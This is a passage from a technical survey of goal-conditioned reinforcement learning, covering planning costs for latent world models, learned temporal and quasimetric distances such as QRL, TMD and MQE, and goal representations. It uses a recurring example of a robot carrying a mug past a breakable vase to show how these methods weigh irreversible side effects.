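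*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* replaces latent distance with a learned estimate of the steps remaining to the goal. In TwoRoom, with goals 100 steps away, this raised CEM's success rate from 13.3% to 73.0% with the LeWM world model but made little difference with PLDM (52.0% before and 49.3% after).

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, keep the latent distance and add a second term. A decoder D estimates a numerical description of the state, such as the positions of objects, from each predicted latent. The planner minimizes

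E = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² + 10 × mean ‖D(ẑ_k) − y_g‖²,

where y_g is the goal's numerical description and the mean covers every coordinate of the last two predictions. Average success on LeWM's four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%.

Most of that gain appears to come from other changes. Pham and Bera also replaced CEM with a method that follows the gradient of E, starting from actions proposed by a network that imitates recorded behaviour. In tests with 50 trials per task, LeWM with CEM averaged 77.0%, the new planner with the latent distance alone averaged 91.0%, and the full method averaged 96.5%. The added term accounts for 5.5 of the 19.5 points gained. Used alone, the term reached only 52.0%. It also requires someone to supply numbers for the goal, which using a goal image was meant to avoid.

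### What the success rates leave out

These success rates measure only a few positions and angles. The cube test, for example, checks only the cube, though there is little else to damage, since the cube is the only loose object in that task and TwoRoom and Reacher have none. A trial also counts as a success as soon as it passes the test, even if the robot would have knocked something over on the next step. The tested features may also count unequally. On PushT, Hara and Suzuki found that the agent's own position typically made up 86% of the squared position error, so that score depends more on where the agent stopped than on the block.

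In the room with the mug, the terminal cost compares the whole latent with the goal, while a test like the one for the cube would check only the mug. Suppose that leaving the mug on the table moves the latent by 3 units and leaving the lamp on moves it by 0.5. One encoder registers a broken vase clearly, with a shift of 2, and another barely registers it, with a shift of 0.1. Squaring the shifts gives these costs:

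| Plan | Cost, vase registered clearly | Cost, vase barely registered | Test of the mug's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the mug on the table | 9 | 9 | fails |
| Direct route, vase broken | 4 | 0.01 | passes |
| Middle route, lamp left on | 0.25 | 0.25 | passes |
| Middle route, lamp switched off | 0 | 0 | passes |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | passes |

With a 25-step horizon and perfect predictions, the planner avoids breaking the vase with either encoder. But with the encoder that barely represents the vase, the direct route scores only 0.01 worse, so prediction errors of a few hundredths would often make it look best. With an 8-step horizon, the planner would choose the direct route even with perfect predictions. The benchmark success rate would be 100% with either encoder.

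Some of the methods that raise success could make the vase less safe. If the adapter's success signal checks only the mug, some attempts that break the vase will count as successes. Suppose each step towards the shelf lowers the cost by 0.1 and breaking the vase raises it by 1. A step that does both raises the cost by 0.9, but the training rule requires the later image to have a lower cost than the earlier one. Training on such pairs would reduce the vase's effect on the cost until the image with the broken vase had the lower cost. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's environments contain nothing breakable, so this didn't arise in their experiments.

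The effect of Pham and Bera's method depends on what the numerical description includes. If it covers only the mug, and the detour leaves the mug a tenth of a standard deviation off in every coordinate, the added term is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. That is ten times the penalty for a broken vase that the encoder barely registers, so the planner would break the vase to place the mug more precisely. If the description includes the vase, the same term protects it.

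The graph cost has a different problem, because the graph's links can be followed in both directions. If the training images with broken vases form a separate cluster, the procedure from You and colleagues joins it to the rest with the shortest available link. The graph then contains a path from a broken vase back to a whole one, though no action could restore the vase. Breaking the vase may still add to the cost, but the graph represents the damage as reversible.

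Hara and Suzuki found some direct evidence that improving one feature can make another harder to read. When they trained LeWM on the hand's position alone, the readout error for the bottom cube in the stacking task, which the hand never touches, rose from 0.96 cm to 3.49 cm, and the share of images with an error above 4 cm rose from 3% to 43%. Training on both cubes avoided this, but someone had to include the bottom cube in the loss. The success test doesn't check the bottom cube, so we can't tell from the success rate whether the robot moved it.

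## Distances measured in steps

The distance between two latents depends on how training arranged the images, so a planner that minimizes this distance may penalize breaking a vase heavily or hardly at all. Temporal distance, the number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to another, depends on the environment. For example, a lamp left on is 2 steps from being off, but a broken vase can't be mended in any number of steps.

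### From a value to a number of steps

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal g, the episode then ends, and γ discounts the reward for each step taken. Let V*(s, g) be the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. The temporal distance is

d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g).

In a deterministic environment, this distance equals the length of the shortest route, which the best policy takes under such a reward. If that route has n steps, V* is γ^n and its logarithm to base γ is n. For example, with γ = 0.95, the direct route to the shelf had a value of 0.735 when only the mug counted, and log 0.735 / log 0.95 ≈ 6. If no route exists, V* is 0 and the distance is infinite.

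The usual reward of −1 per step contains the same information, since the number of steps can be calculated from the return V as n = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V). At γ = 0.99, a plan that never passes the test has a return of −100, which corresponds to an infinite distance.

An agent can travel from state s to goal g through any state w, and the best route to g is at least as good as that one. Temporal distance therefore obeys the triangle inequality, d*(s, g) ≤ d*(s, w) + d*(w, g). It is a quasimetric because the distance from s to g can differ from the distance from g to s. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) also proves the converse, that every quasimetric on a set of states gives the lowest cost of travel between them in some possible environment. Without knowing an environment's dynamics, we can therefore assume only that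 its distances form a quasimetric.

### How chance affects the distance

When outcomes are random, the number of steps T varies between attempts. V* is then the average of γ^T under the best policy, and an attempt that never arrives contributes 0. If a route takes n steps and succeeds with probability q, and a failure is permanent, the distance along it is

log_γ(q γ^n) = n + log_γ q.

The risk of failure therefore counts as extra steps. Suppose the direct route broke the vase on only one trip in ten, and the goal required a whole vase. At γ = 0.99, a 10% risk adds about 10.5 steps, so the direct route counts as 16.5 steps. The robot prefers the middle route, which takes 10 steps including switching off the lamp. At γ = 0.95, the same risk adds only about 2 steps, so the direct route counts as about 8 and the robot takes it despite the risk to the vase. Programmers often choose γ to make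 training work well, but here it also determines how much delay the robot will accept to avoid permanent damage.

In *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025) instead use the minimum action distance, which is the smallest number of steps after which the agent has any chance of being at the goal. The risky route would count as 6 steps even if the agent broke the vase nine times out of ten. They consider this an advantage, because the distance stays the same when the probabilities change, as long as the same outcomes remain possible. That may help an agent transfer what it has learned to a similar world, but the distance is a poor guide for carrying a mug past a vase because it ignores how likely the vase is to break.

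The expected number of steps has the opposite problem, since even a tiny chance of never arriving makes it infinite. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, argue that distances defined by arrival times break down when outcomes are random. They propose the successor distance,

d_SD(s, g) = min over π of log [ p^π(g | g) / p^π(g | s) ],

where p^π(g | s) is the discounted share of its future that an agent following π spends at g after starting from s. To spend any time at g, the agent must first arrive, and from then on its future is the same as if it had started there. So p^π(g | s) is the average of γ^T times p^π(g | g), and the ratio in the formula is 1 divided by that average. Choosing the best policy gives d_SD = −log V*, which is d* multiplied by log(1/γ). At γ = 0.99, each step counts as about 0.01. Myers and colleagues proved that the successor distance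 obeys the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random.

### Why direction matters

Breaking the vase takes one step, so the distance from "whole" to "broken" is 1, while the distance from "broken" to "whole" is infinite. An ordinary norm between latents, ‖E(s) − E(g)‖, is the same in both directions. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* states the general result that no symmetric distance can exactly represent travel times that differ by direction.

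A learned symmetric distance is likely to be wrong for the vase. The recordings may show a vase breaking many times but never a broken vase becoming whole. The only direct evidence about these two states is then that a whole vase can break in one step, and a symmetric model that fits this evidence also places the broken vase one step from being whole.

A quasimetric network avoids this with a final layer that computes a directed distance between latents. Steccanella and colleagues propose a simple one:

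d(x, y) = α max_i relu(x_i − y_i) + (1 − α) mean_i relu(x_i − y_i),

where relu changes negative numbers to 0 and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α = 1, a whole vase has the latent (1, 0) and a broken one has (0, 1000). Going from whole to broken, the differences are 1 and −1000, so the distance is 1. In the other direction they are −1 and 1000, so the distance is 1000. A Euclidean distance would be about 1000 both ways. No network of this kind can output infinity, but it can output a number larger than any journey the robot would make.

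Wang and colleagues use a more flexible layer, the interval quasimetric embedding (IQE), which arranges each latent in rows. Wherever an entry of y is larger than the matching entry of x, IQE marks the interval between the two values on a number line. It then measures how much of the line the intervals in each row cover, counting overlaps once. Myers and colleagues (2024) use a metric residual network (MRN), which adds a directed term to an ordinary norm. Each of these layers obeys the triangle inequality whatever the encoder produces, so training doesn't have to enforce it.

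### Learning distances from recordings

A learned distance can describe either the best policy or the behaviour that produced the data. The simplest method describes that behaviour by training a network to predict the gap j − i between two states s_i and s_j from the same recording. With a squared error, the best prediction is the average gap. If half the recordings take 12 steps to bring the mug to the shelf and half take 30, the network learns a distance of 21 steps.

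Myers, Zheng and colleagues (*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, 2025) count Hartikainen and colleagues' dynamical distance learning among methods that usually estimate the distance under the recorded behaviour. This distance depends on habits as well as on what is possible. If the people in a house usually leave a lamp on for an hour, the distance from lit to off is about an hour, even if the switch is two steps away.

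Every recorded gap is also an upper bound on the shortest distance, since the recording shows that the journey is possible in that many steps. An earlier method that Steccanella and colleagues build on, PlanDist, therefore adds a penalty for exceeding it:

L = mean of [ (d(s_i, s_j) − (j − i))² + w relu(d(s_i, s_j) − (j − i))² ].

In the mug example, w = 10 lowers the learned distance from 21 to 13.5, much closer to the true minimum of 12. The new method, MadDist, replaces PlanDist's symmetric distance with a quasimetric. It also divides each error by the number of steps between the two states, so that pairs many steps apart don't dominate training. Finally, it pushes random pairs of states apart until their learned distance reaches a chosen maximum.

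Value learning is meant to estimate the distance under the best policy. It moves the estimate for a state towards one step plus the estimate for the next state, assuming the agent acts as well as it can from there. This makes it possible to combine the first half of one recorded trajectory with the second half of another, which researchers call stitching. But because each estimate depends on the next, errors accumulate over long distances.

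An agent can reduce this problem by using its learned distance only for short journeys and searching for the long ones:

1. It stores states from its experience.
2. It draws an arrow from one stored state to another if the learned distance between them is below a limit.
3. It finds the shortest path along the arrows to the goal and heads for the first state on that path.

Sakib and colleagues' planner does something similar with recorded images. In You and colleagues' graph, two-way links made a broken vase look repairable. Directed arrows avoid this problem, though one mistaken arrow from "broken" to "whole" would bring it back.

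#### Pulling states apart

Wang and colleagues' method, Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL), starts from the recorded steps and finds the largest distances that are consistent with them. If each step costs 1, its objective is to

maximize the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′,

where d is a quasimetric network. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains, which can move only until the shortest chain is tight. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two states can't exceed the length of any recorded route between them. Maximizing the distance then makes it equal to the length of the shortest one.

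If no sequence of steps turns a broken vase into a whole one, the distance from broken to whole has no upper limit, and the objective keeps increasing it. Wang and colleagues give distances that are already large less influence on the objective, because otherwise the network's weights tend to grow and training slows down.

QRL assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. When outcomes are random, QRL treats a lucky outcome in the data as a step the agent can take at will. Steccanella and colleagues prove that the largest distance satisfying such constraints is the minimum action distance, so even a perfectly trained QRL would count the risky route past the vase as 6 steps.

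Putting a quasimetric network into an existing value-learning method has mixed results. Wang and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, using recordings of random driving. They scored each method on nine goal states, with 100 as the score of a policy that knows exactly how the car moves. Q-learning scored 22.1 with an ordinary network and 85.5 with a quasimetric one, almost the same as QRL's 85.6. But on the Fetch robot tasks, value learning with a quasimetric network gave some of the worst results, while QRL learned quickly.

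Wang and colleagues think value learning has trouble because it must first represent the values of half-trained policies, and those values may break the triangle inequality. For instance, a half-trained policy might be able to reach the table, and to get from the table to the shelf, but fail to reach the shelf from its starting point. The learned distance from the start to the shelf would then have to be longer than the two parts combined, which a quasimetric network can't represent.

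### Contrastive methods

Contrastive learning trains a network to tell a state's real future from unrelated states. Each training example contains a state s_i, an action a_i and a goal g_i that the same recording reached some random number of steps later. One version asks the network to identify which state and action in a batch led to each goal, by maximizing

Σ_i log [ exp(−d((s_i, a_i), g_i)) / Σ_j exp(−d((s_j, a_j), g_i)) ].

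This makes d small for pairs that often lead to the goal soon and large for other pairs. If d is a quasimetric network, the optimal solution is the successor distance under the recorded behaviour.

Myers and colleagues' 2024 method learns its distance from a contrastive objective of this kind. They tested it in a simple navigation task with four types of recording, each showing movement in only one direction. The agent had to combine pieces of different recordings to travel between places that never appeared in the same one. The method reached about 80% of random goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. The methods it beat included contrastive learning without a quasimetric network, so the triangle inequality probably accounts for much of the gain.

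Their 2025 method, Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), starts from the same kind of distance and adds two conditions that turn it into the distance under the best policy:

- d(s, (s, a)) = 0 for every action a, because choosing an action takes no time.
- exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ × the average of exp(−d(s′, g)) over the possible next states s′.

The first condition and the triangle inequality together give d(s, g) ≤ d((s, a), g) for every action a, so the distance from a state is never longer than the distance through its best action. The second condition averages over the possible next states, so the distance doesn't assume a lucky outcome. Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying these conditions leads to the distance under the best policy, provided the recorded behaviour covers every state and action.

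TMD had the highest success rate on ten of the 16 OGBench datasets it was tested on. Mazes with teleporters, whose outcomes are random, should suit it especially well. In one such maze, TMD reached 29.3% of goals, compared with 8.6% for QRL and 4.1% for contrastive RL, an earlier method without a quasimetric network. But simple imitation reached 31.5%, and a value-learning method called GCIVL reached 44.4%. In another teleporter maze, with a four-legged robot and data from random exploration, TMD reached 49.6% and the next best method, again GCIVL, reached 32.0%. TMD handles randomness better than QRL, but it doesn't always beat methods that use no quasimetric.

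Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, changed the second condition to look several steps ahead. Their method, Multistep Quasimetric Estimation (MQE), trains the network towards

exp(−d((s_t, a_t), g)) = average of γ^k exp(−d(s_{t+k}, g)),

where s_{t+k} is the state k steps later in the recording. The number k is sometimes 1 and otherwise random, up to the number of steps between the state and the goal. Estimates over long distances then need fewer successive updates and accumulate fewer errors. On the hardest humanoid maze, MQE succeeded 26.5% of the time with this mixture and never when k was always 1.

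The two papers share several datasets, on which the methods had these success rates:

| Task | QRL | Contrastive RL | TMD | MQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 35.1% |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze, short recordings | 0.4% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 26.5% |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze, long recordings | 0.4% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 46.5% |
| Arm in a scene with several objects, noisy recordings | 9.1% | 1.2% | 19.6% | 30.8% |
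| Arm moving three cubes, camera images, noisy recordings | 8.6% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 25.0% |

Across their 19 datasets, Zheng and colleagues report average success rates of 36.3% for MQE, 13.0% for TMD and 18.7% for HIQL, which uses intermediate goals. MQE's individual rates average about 38%, but this doesn't change the ranking. They describe MQE's result on the second task in the table as a tenfold improvement over the best earlier methods, but it is about four times TMD's rate. HIQL did much better than MQE on some tasks where an arm worked from camera images. For example, it solved a button puzzle 60.1% of the time, compared with 17.9% for MQE.

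On a real robot arm, Zheng and colleagues gave each method a photograph as its goal and ran 15 trials per task. MQE moved two objects to their places in 10 trials, and the best alternative did so in 6. With four objects, only MQE succeeded, in 2 trials. The training data contained no recordings of several such moves in a row.

Looking further ahead weakens the theoretical guarantee, because the steps between s_t and s_{t+k} follow the recorded behaviour even where a better route exists. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and full coverage of actions, MQE's policy is at least as good as the recorded one, but they don't prove that it is optimal. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that the method can be sensitive when the quasimetric structure doesn't fit the problem well.

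### The room measured in steps

Suppose the goal is again the full state of the room without the clock. The plans end at these distances from it:

| Plan | Steps taken | Steps from the final state to the goal | Tolerance 0 | Tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, vase broken | 6 | infinite | fails | fails |
| Middle route, lamp left on | 8 | 2 | fails | passes |
| Middle route, lamp switched off | 10 | 0 | passes | passes |
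| Detour | 12 | 0 | passes | passes |

A state with the broken vase is infinitely many steps from the goal, so no finite tolerance accepts it. This is true however small the vase is in the image and whatever units describe the state, and nobody has to choose a weight for the vase. Pixel distance gave the same error to the direct route, which breaks the vase, and to the middle route with the lamp left on, which ends only 2 steps from the goal.

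With a tolerance of 2 steps, though, the robot finishes after 8 steps and leaves the lamp on. The test limits how many steps remain but not what they are for. If the robot had switched off the lamp on the way, it would also pass with the mug still 2 steps short of the shelf. Even the detour would pass after 10 steps, before the robot had delivered the mug. A programmer who allows some error in the mug's position therefore allows the same number of steps of error in everything else.

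### Cheap to undo and impossible to undo

Exact temporal distance penalizes a change to a feature according to how many steps the robot needs to undo it, which can differ greatly from how much people care about the feature. A state with a gas tap left open might be only one step from the goal, because the robot could close the tap in one step. With a tolerance of two steps, the robot can leave the tap open and still count as having reached the goal. The distance counts the steps needed if the robot starts restoring things at once, and does not account for what happens if the episode ends with the tap still open.

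A repair can also take few steps without restoring what was lost. If an identical spare were in the cupboard, a broken vase would be only 3 steps from the goal. With a tolerance of 3 steps, the pieces on the floor would then count as reaching the goal, even if the original had been a wedding present.

The distance gives far too much weight to trivial changes that nobody can undo. Suppose the goal state includes a flower with all its petals, and one petal falls off while the robot is carrying the mug. Every plan then ends infinitely far from the goal, so the robot has no reason to protect the vase, just as when the exact test included the clock.

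Infinite distances also can't distinguish one broken vase from a hundred. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, developed a measure that can. They learn a number h(s) for each state by maximizing its average increase,

average of [ h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t) ],

plus a term that stops h from growing without limit. States that tend to come later, such as those with more broken vases, get higher values. A change that happens equally often in both directions leaves h the same on average. Rahaman and colleagues found that going from no broken vases to a hundred raises h about a hundred times as much as breaking one.

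But h doesn't measure travel time, and two states with no route between them can have the same h. It is more useful for comparing amounts of irreversible change than for guiding a robot to a shelf. (Some penalties for side effects use reachability in a related way, by charging the agent when it makes certain states harder to reach.)

### Damage that never happened in the recordings

A learned distance can be wrong about a broken vase if no vase broke in the training data. None of the experiments above tests this, but the way the methods work suggests it. Regression on time gaps has no training pairs that include a broken vase. QRL increases distances only between states it samples, so it never pushes states with a broken vase away from the goal. The guarantees for TMD and MQE require data that covers the relevant states and actions.

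The network still outputs a distance for a room with a broken vase, based on similar states in its training data. If the encoder represents the broken vase almost the same way as a whole one, that output will be close to the distance for a whole vase, and the robot will behave as if it had done no damage.

In the MountainCar experiment, Wang and colleagues calculated the best policy from the recorded transitions alone, and it scored 75.9 on the nine goals, while QRL scored 85.6. QRL's learned distance had evidently generalized correctly to movements absent from the data. But in a room, the same kind of generalization might lead a network to infer a route from a broken vase back to a whole one, because many other changes to the room are reversible.

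The recordings can also make reversible changes look permanent. If they show people turning the lamp on but never off, QRL has no chain of steps from "on" to "off" and may learn a large distance between them, as it would from a broken vase to an intact one. The robot would then avoid the lamp as carefully as the vase. This is less harmful than breaking something, but if the lamp was already on when the robot started, a goal with the lamp off would appear unreachable.

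Rahaman and colleagues note that recordings of an expert in kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery, could show more vases becoming whole than breaking. The method would then wrongly give lower values of h to states with more broken vases, as if vases naturally mended themselves. To avoid this, the researchers collect data with random actions, which are very unlikely to repair anything. However, random actions explore poorly in complex environments, so they may never reach the vase.

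Researchers have tested learned distances on changes that are easier in one direction than the other. In MountainCar, training with QRL's objective gave a score of 85.6 on the nine goals with a quasimetric and 73.3 with a symmetric distance. For the single goal at the top of the hill, the symmetric distance did just as well. The advantage of a quasimetric therefore depends on which goals the agent must reach. A car that has rolled down a hill can usually drive back up, so MountainCar tests unequal travel times more than permanent change.

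Steccanella and colleagues built environments where they knew the true minimum action distances. In CliffWalking, an agent that falls off a cliff returns to the start in a single step. It can still walk back to where it fell, but that can take many steps. MadDist estimated these distances more accurately than QRL, and both MadDist and its value-learning variant did much better than a method restricted to symmetric distances. PlanDist with a quasimetric also did worse than MadDist, so a directed distance still needs a suitable training objective.

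Another of their environments, KeyDoorGridWorld, resembles the broken vase example more closely. The agent can pick up a key but never drop it, so it can't return to a state without the key. The methods were trained on 100 recordings of random movement in this environment. If some of those recordings include the agent picking up the key, the environment tests how the methods handle a permanent change that appears in their training data.

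Their accuracy measures also suit permanent changes poorly. These include the correlation between true and learned distances and the consistency of the ratio between them, neither of which is defined when a true distance is infinite. A network could do well on every possible journey and still give too small a distance for an impossible one. Researchers could test the argument about unseen damage by removing every recording in which the agent picks up the key, training on the rest, and checking whether the learned distance from holding the key to not holding it is larger than for any journey the agent can make.

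## Goal representations used as input to the policy

A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as φ(g), so it has to act the same way for any two goals with the same φ(g), even if their rewards differ. Sharing a representation does no harm if both goals require the same actions, and it gives the policy fewer cases to learn. Researchers have proposed several rules for which goals may share a representation. Some compare the actions the goals require, and others compare the number of steps needed to reach them.

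### Comparing goals by the actions they require

Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, start with a policy π that can already reach many states and compare what it does for different goals. The actionable distance between two goal states s₁ and s₂ is

D_Act(s₁, s₂) = average over s of [ D_KL(π(·|s, s₁) ‖ π(·|s, s₂)) + D_KL(π(·|s, s₂) ‖ π(·|s, s₁)) ].

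The average runs over recorded states s, and each D_KL term measures how much the policy's action probabilities change when the goal changes. An encoder then learns a representation in which the Euclidean distance between two states matches D_Act. Training also rewards π for acting randomly, so π strongly favors one action only where the choice matters.

In the room with the mug, the robot can deliver the mug by the middle route and switch off the lamp in 10 steps. The goals "lamp off" and "lamp on" require the same action in the first 8 steps and different actions in the last 2. If the policy π takes its preferred action 98% of the time and one alternative 2% of the time, each state where the preferred actions differ contributes 2 × 0.96 × ln 49 ≈ 7.5, so the average over the ten states is about 1.5. A goal with a broken vase would require a different action in most of the ten states, so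 it would be several times further away. But if π learned from a reward that depends only on the mug, it would act the same way for all three goals, so the distances between them would be zero.

Ghosh and colleagues found that their representation of a four-legged robot changed a lot with the robot's location and very little with its joint angles. In a pushing task, the representation changed with the block's position and only slightly with the arm. A variational autoencoder trained on the same data did not separate the features in this way.

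In another task, a dangerous region lay between the four-legged robot and its target. The original goal-conditioned policy walked straight through the region and scored −760, because its goal specified only where to end up. A new policy was given the learned representation of the robot's state and trained with a reward for this task. The reward made the robot avoid the region, and the representation made learning faster. After 100 rounds of training, the new policy reached the target reliably, while the next best method reached it only 5% of the time.

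### Grouping states and goals that work alike

Bisimulation, an older way of grouping states, treats two states as equivalent if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this to pairs of a state and a goal. Closing a red drawer on the left of a table and closing a blue one on the right can then count as the same task.

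Exact equivalence is too strict for camera images, so they train an encoder φ(s, g) to match a distance that considers only the policy's own actions:

d(s_i, g_i; s_j, g_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ × the distance between the next pairs.

The policy's expected returns on two state-goal pairs provably differ by at most the distance between the pairs. A second encoder ψ, for single states, is trained so that ψ(g) − ψ(s) approximates φ(s, g), the first encoder's output for the pair. A user can then specify a task with before and after images from a different scene.

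Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested a simulated arm with two drawers and a button, giving it only an example from another scene. The drawers varied in colour and position, and up to four other objects stood nearby. The arm succeeded 40% of the time with their method, compared with 28% with the best alternative, a variational autoencoder.

The distance used in training is weaker than the definition it came from. When the environment and policy are deterministic, it equals the sum of γ^t |r_{i,t} − r_{j,t}| over the steps t. If the reward is 0 until the goal and 1 on arrival, any two tasks that take the policy 20 steps are at distance zero, even if one is opening a drawer and the other is pressing a button. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps largely determines how close two tasks are. Their network evidently encoded more than the number of steps, since the arm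 often performed the right task.

They also looked at which recorded pairs the encoder placed closest together. These usually involved the same task but differed in the drawer's colour and the objects around it. Placing such pairs close together is useful if the arm leaves the objects alone in both cases. But they didn't check whether the encoder separates "open the drawer" from "open the drawer and knock over the bottle". If both take the same number of steps, the training distance between them is zero.

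### A goal as its distances from every state

*Dual Goal Representations* avoids this problem by recording many distances for each goal. Park and colleagues represent a goal by the temporal distance to it (the number of steps needed under the best policy) from every state:

φ^∨(g) = the function that maps each state s to d*(s, g).

With K states, this is a list of K numbers. For the room without its clock, two entries of the list are enough to separate three goals that all have the mug on the shelf:

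| Goal | Steps from the start | Steps from "mug on shelf, vase broken, lamp off" |
|---|---|---|
| Vase whole, lamp off | 10 | infinite |
| Vase whole, lamp on | 8 | infinite |
| Vase broken, lamp off | 6 | 0 |

Units and image size don't affect these numbers. If the list contains discounted returns instead of step counts, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the infinite distances become −100. The two goals with a whole vase then differ by about 1.8 in the first entry, while breaking the vase changes the second entry by 100.

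Park and colleagues prove that this representation is sufficient, meaning that some policy that receives only s and φ^∨(g) does as well as the best policy that receives g itself. This policy looks up the distance from each possible next state s′ to the goal and takes the action with the highest average of γ^{d*(s′, g)}, which is proportional to the action's value under the best policy. If transitions are deterministic, the policy moves to the neighbouring state with the shortest distance to the goal.

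Nobody can store a distance from every possible camera image, so the practical method approximates the list:

1. It trains two encoders, ψ for states and φ for goals, so that the inner product ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) estimates the best return available from s when the goal is g.
2. It keeps φ(g), which has 256 numbers in most tasks. Since pairing φ(g) with any ψ(s) gives an estimate of the distance from s, φ(g) can stand in for the full list.
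3. An existing offline algorithm trains a policy that receives s and φ(g).

An inner product with enough terms can approximate any function of s and g, including distances that differ by direction. Park and colleagues also tried the Euclidean distance between two codes, which is always symmetric. It lowered average success from 42% to 38% on the 13 tasks below that use numerical states, but did better on a task with several household objects.

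#### Results on 20 tasks

The main tests used 20 OGBench tasks, 13 with numerical states and 7 with camera images. With GCIVL, a value-learning algorithm, success on the first 13 averaged 41% with dual representations and 34% with raw goals. The gain came entirely from tasks with a robot arm, as the averages for each group show:

| Tasks | Raw goals | Dual representations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 navigation tasks (seven mazes and football), numerical states | 36.8% | 36.0% |
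| 5 arm tasks, numerical states | 30.4% | 49.8% |
| 5 tasks with images, without the puzzles | 35.8% | 42.2% |
| 2 button puzzles with images | 43.5% | 0% |

Success at moving two cubes rose from 35% to 60%, while dribbling a football fell from 47% to 31%. Dual representations also averaged higher than raw goals with two other algorithms, contrastive RL (39% against 33%) and a form of imitation learning (23% against 20%).

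Raw images did better on average over all seven image tasks, 38% against 30%, because every learned goal representation in the comparison scored zero on both puzzles. Park and colleagues think the zeros come from how the images enter the network. A policy given a raw goal image stacks it with the current image and processes them together, so it can compare the buttons directly. With a learned representation, the policy receives the goal only after a separate network has compressed it. When they made GCIVL process raw images separately, its scores also fell to zero, from 22% on one puzzle and 65% on the other.

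An earlier experiment used exact distances in a "Lights Out" puzzle, where pressing a button toggles it and its neighbours. Each board's code was its list of distances from 64 random boards. The agent learned faster and solved more puzzles with these codes than with the raw boards. Every board had a unique code, so the gain came from presenting the same information in a more useful form. However, the agent used the codes for both its current board and the goal, so we can't tell which of the two helped.

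### What counts as noise

In a second theorem, Park and colleagues prove that two goal observations from the same underlying state have the same dual representation, so the representation excludes detail irrelevant to that state. The theorem assumes a block process, in which an underlying state z changes in response to the agent's actions, and the agent sees an observation s drawn at random from a distribution that depends on z. No observation can come from two different underlying states. The reward is 1 when the current observation and the goal observation come from the same z.

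The reward is the same for both goals, so every policy has the same return under both, and every state has the same distance to both. Grain in a camera image fits this model well, because the grain in each image is independent of everything before it. But the reading of the clock on the wall depends on its previous reading, so the clock has to be part of z. Two goals that differ only in the time then have different representations, even though the robot can't influence the clock.

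A designer could still write a reward that ignores the clock, and the same one-step proof would then merge goals that differ only in the clock's reading. But if the reward compared only the mug's position, the proof would also merge goals that differ in whether the vase is broken. The proof doesn't depend on whether the agent can affect a feature or whether anyone cares about it.

Suppose that the return V(s, g) is 0 only when s = g, as it is with an exact-match reward. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* that if a representation depends only on the goal and is enough to calculate V from every state, it must be different for every goal. If two goals g₁ and g₂ shared a representation, V(g₁, g₂) would equal V(g₁, g₁), which is 0, so g₁ and g₂ would be the same goal. With exact distances, a dual representation therefore merges the goals that the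 reward treats as identical and no others.

Park and colleagues train their encoder with an exact match on the whole observation, so the noise theorem doesn't apply to it directly, and any tolerance of noise has to come from how the network generalizes. They tested this by adding random errors to the goals in three environments, and dual representations lost less performance than raw goals did. This tolerance is useful, but the errors were in numbers the robot can control, such as positions, so in the theorem's terms each error produced a slightly different goal.

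### Knowing the distance without the direction

Hyeon and colleagues study agents in which a high-level policy chooses a nearby subgoal and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. The high-level policy passes the subgoal to the low-level policy as a code Z = φ(s, g), which can depend on the current state as well as the goal. HIQL, a well-known method of this kind, trains the code to predict returns.

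They show what can go wrong using an agent that moves one step left or right along the whole numbers. The best return depends only on the distance |s − g| between the state s and the goal g, so the code Z = |s − g| predicts it perfectly. But the goals s + 1 and s − 1 both have the code 1, and the agent has to move right for one and left for the other. A policy that receives only s and Z can only guess which way to move. The code s − g avoids this because its sign gives the direction.

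A code is action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0,

where A is the best action, and I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the full goal G would still reveal about A once the state S and the code Z are known. In the example, with both goals equally likely, it is one bit for |s − g| and zero for s − g. Hyeon and colleagues prove that the average error of a low-level policy (its KL divergence from the best policy) is the sum of two parts. One part shrinks as the policy improves, and the other is I(A; G | S, Z), which no amount of training can remove without changing the code. Value sufficiency is the same condition with the return V in place of A, and it doesn't imply action sufficiency.

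Park and colleagues' sufficiency theorem is consistent with this. A dual representation contains the distance to the goal from every state, so comparing the distances from the agent's two neighbours on the line gives the direction. The number-line code contains only the distance from the agent's current state, which doesn't give the direction.

The two conditions can also disagree about which goals to merge. Suppose the reward tests everything in the room except the clock, and that a windowsill lies 10 steps away in the opposite direction from the shelf. At the start, we can compare the goal "mug on shelf, vase whole, lamp off" with three others:

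| Other goal | Best distance | Best first action | Code that predicts the return | Code that predicts the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, but lamp on | 8 instead of 10 | same | must separate them | may merge them |
| Same, but vase broken | 6 instead of 10 | different | must separate them | must separate them |
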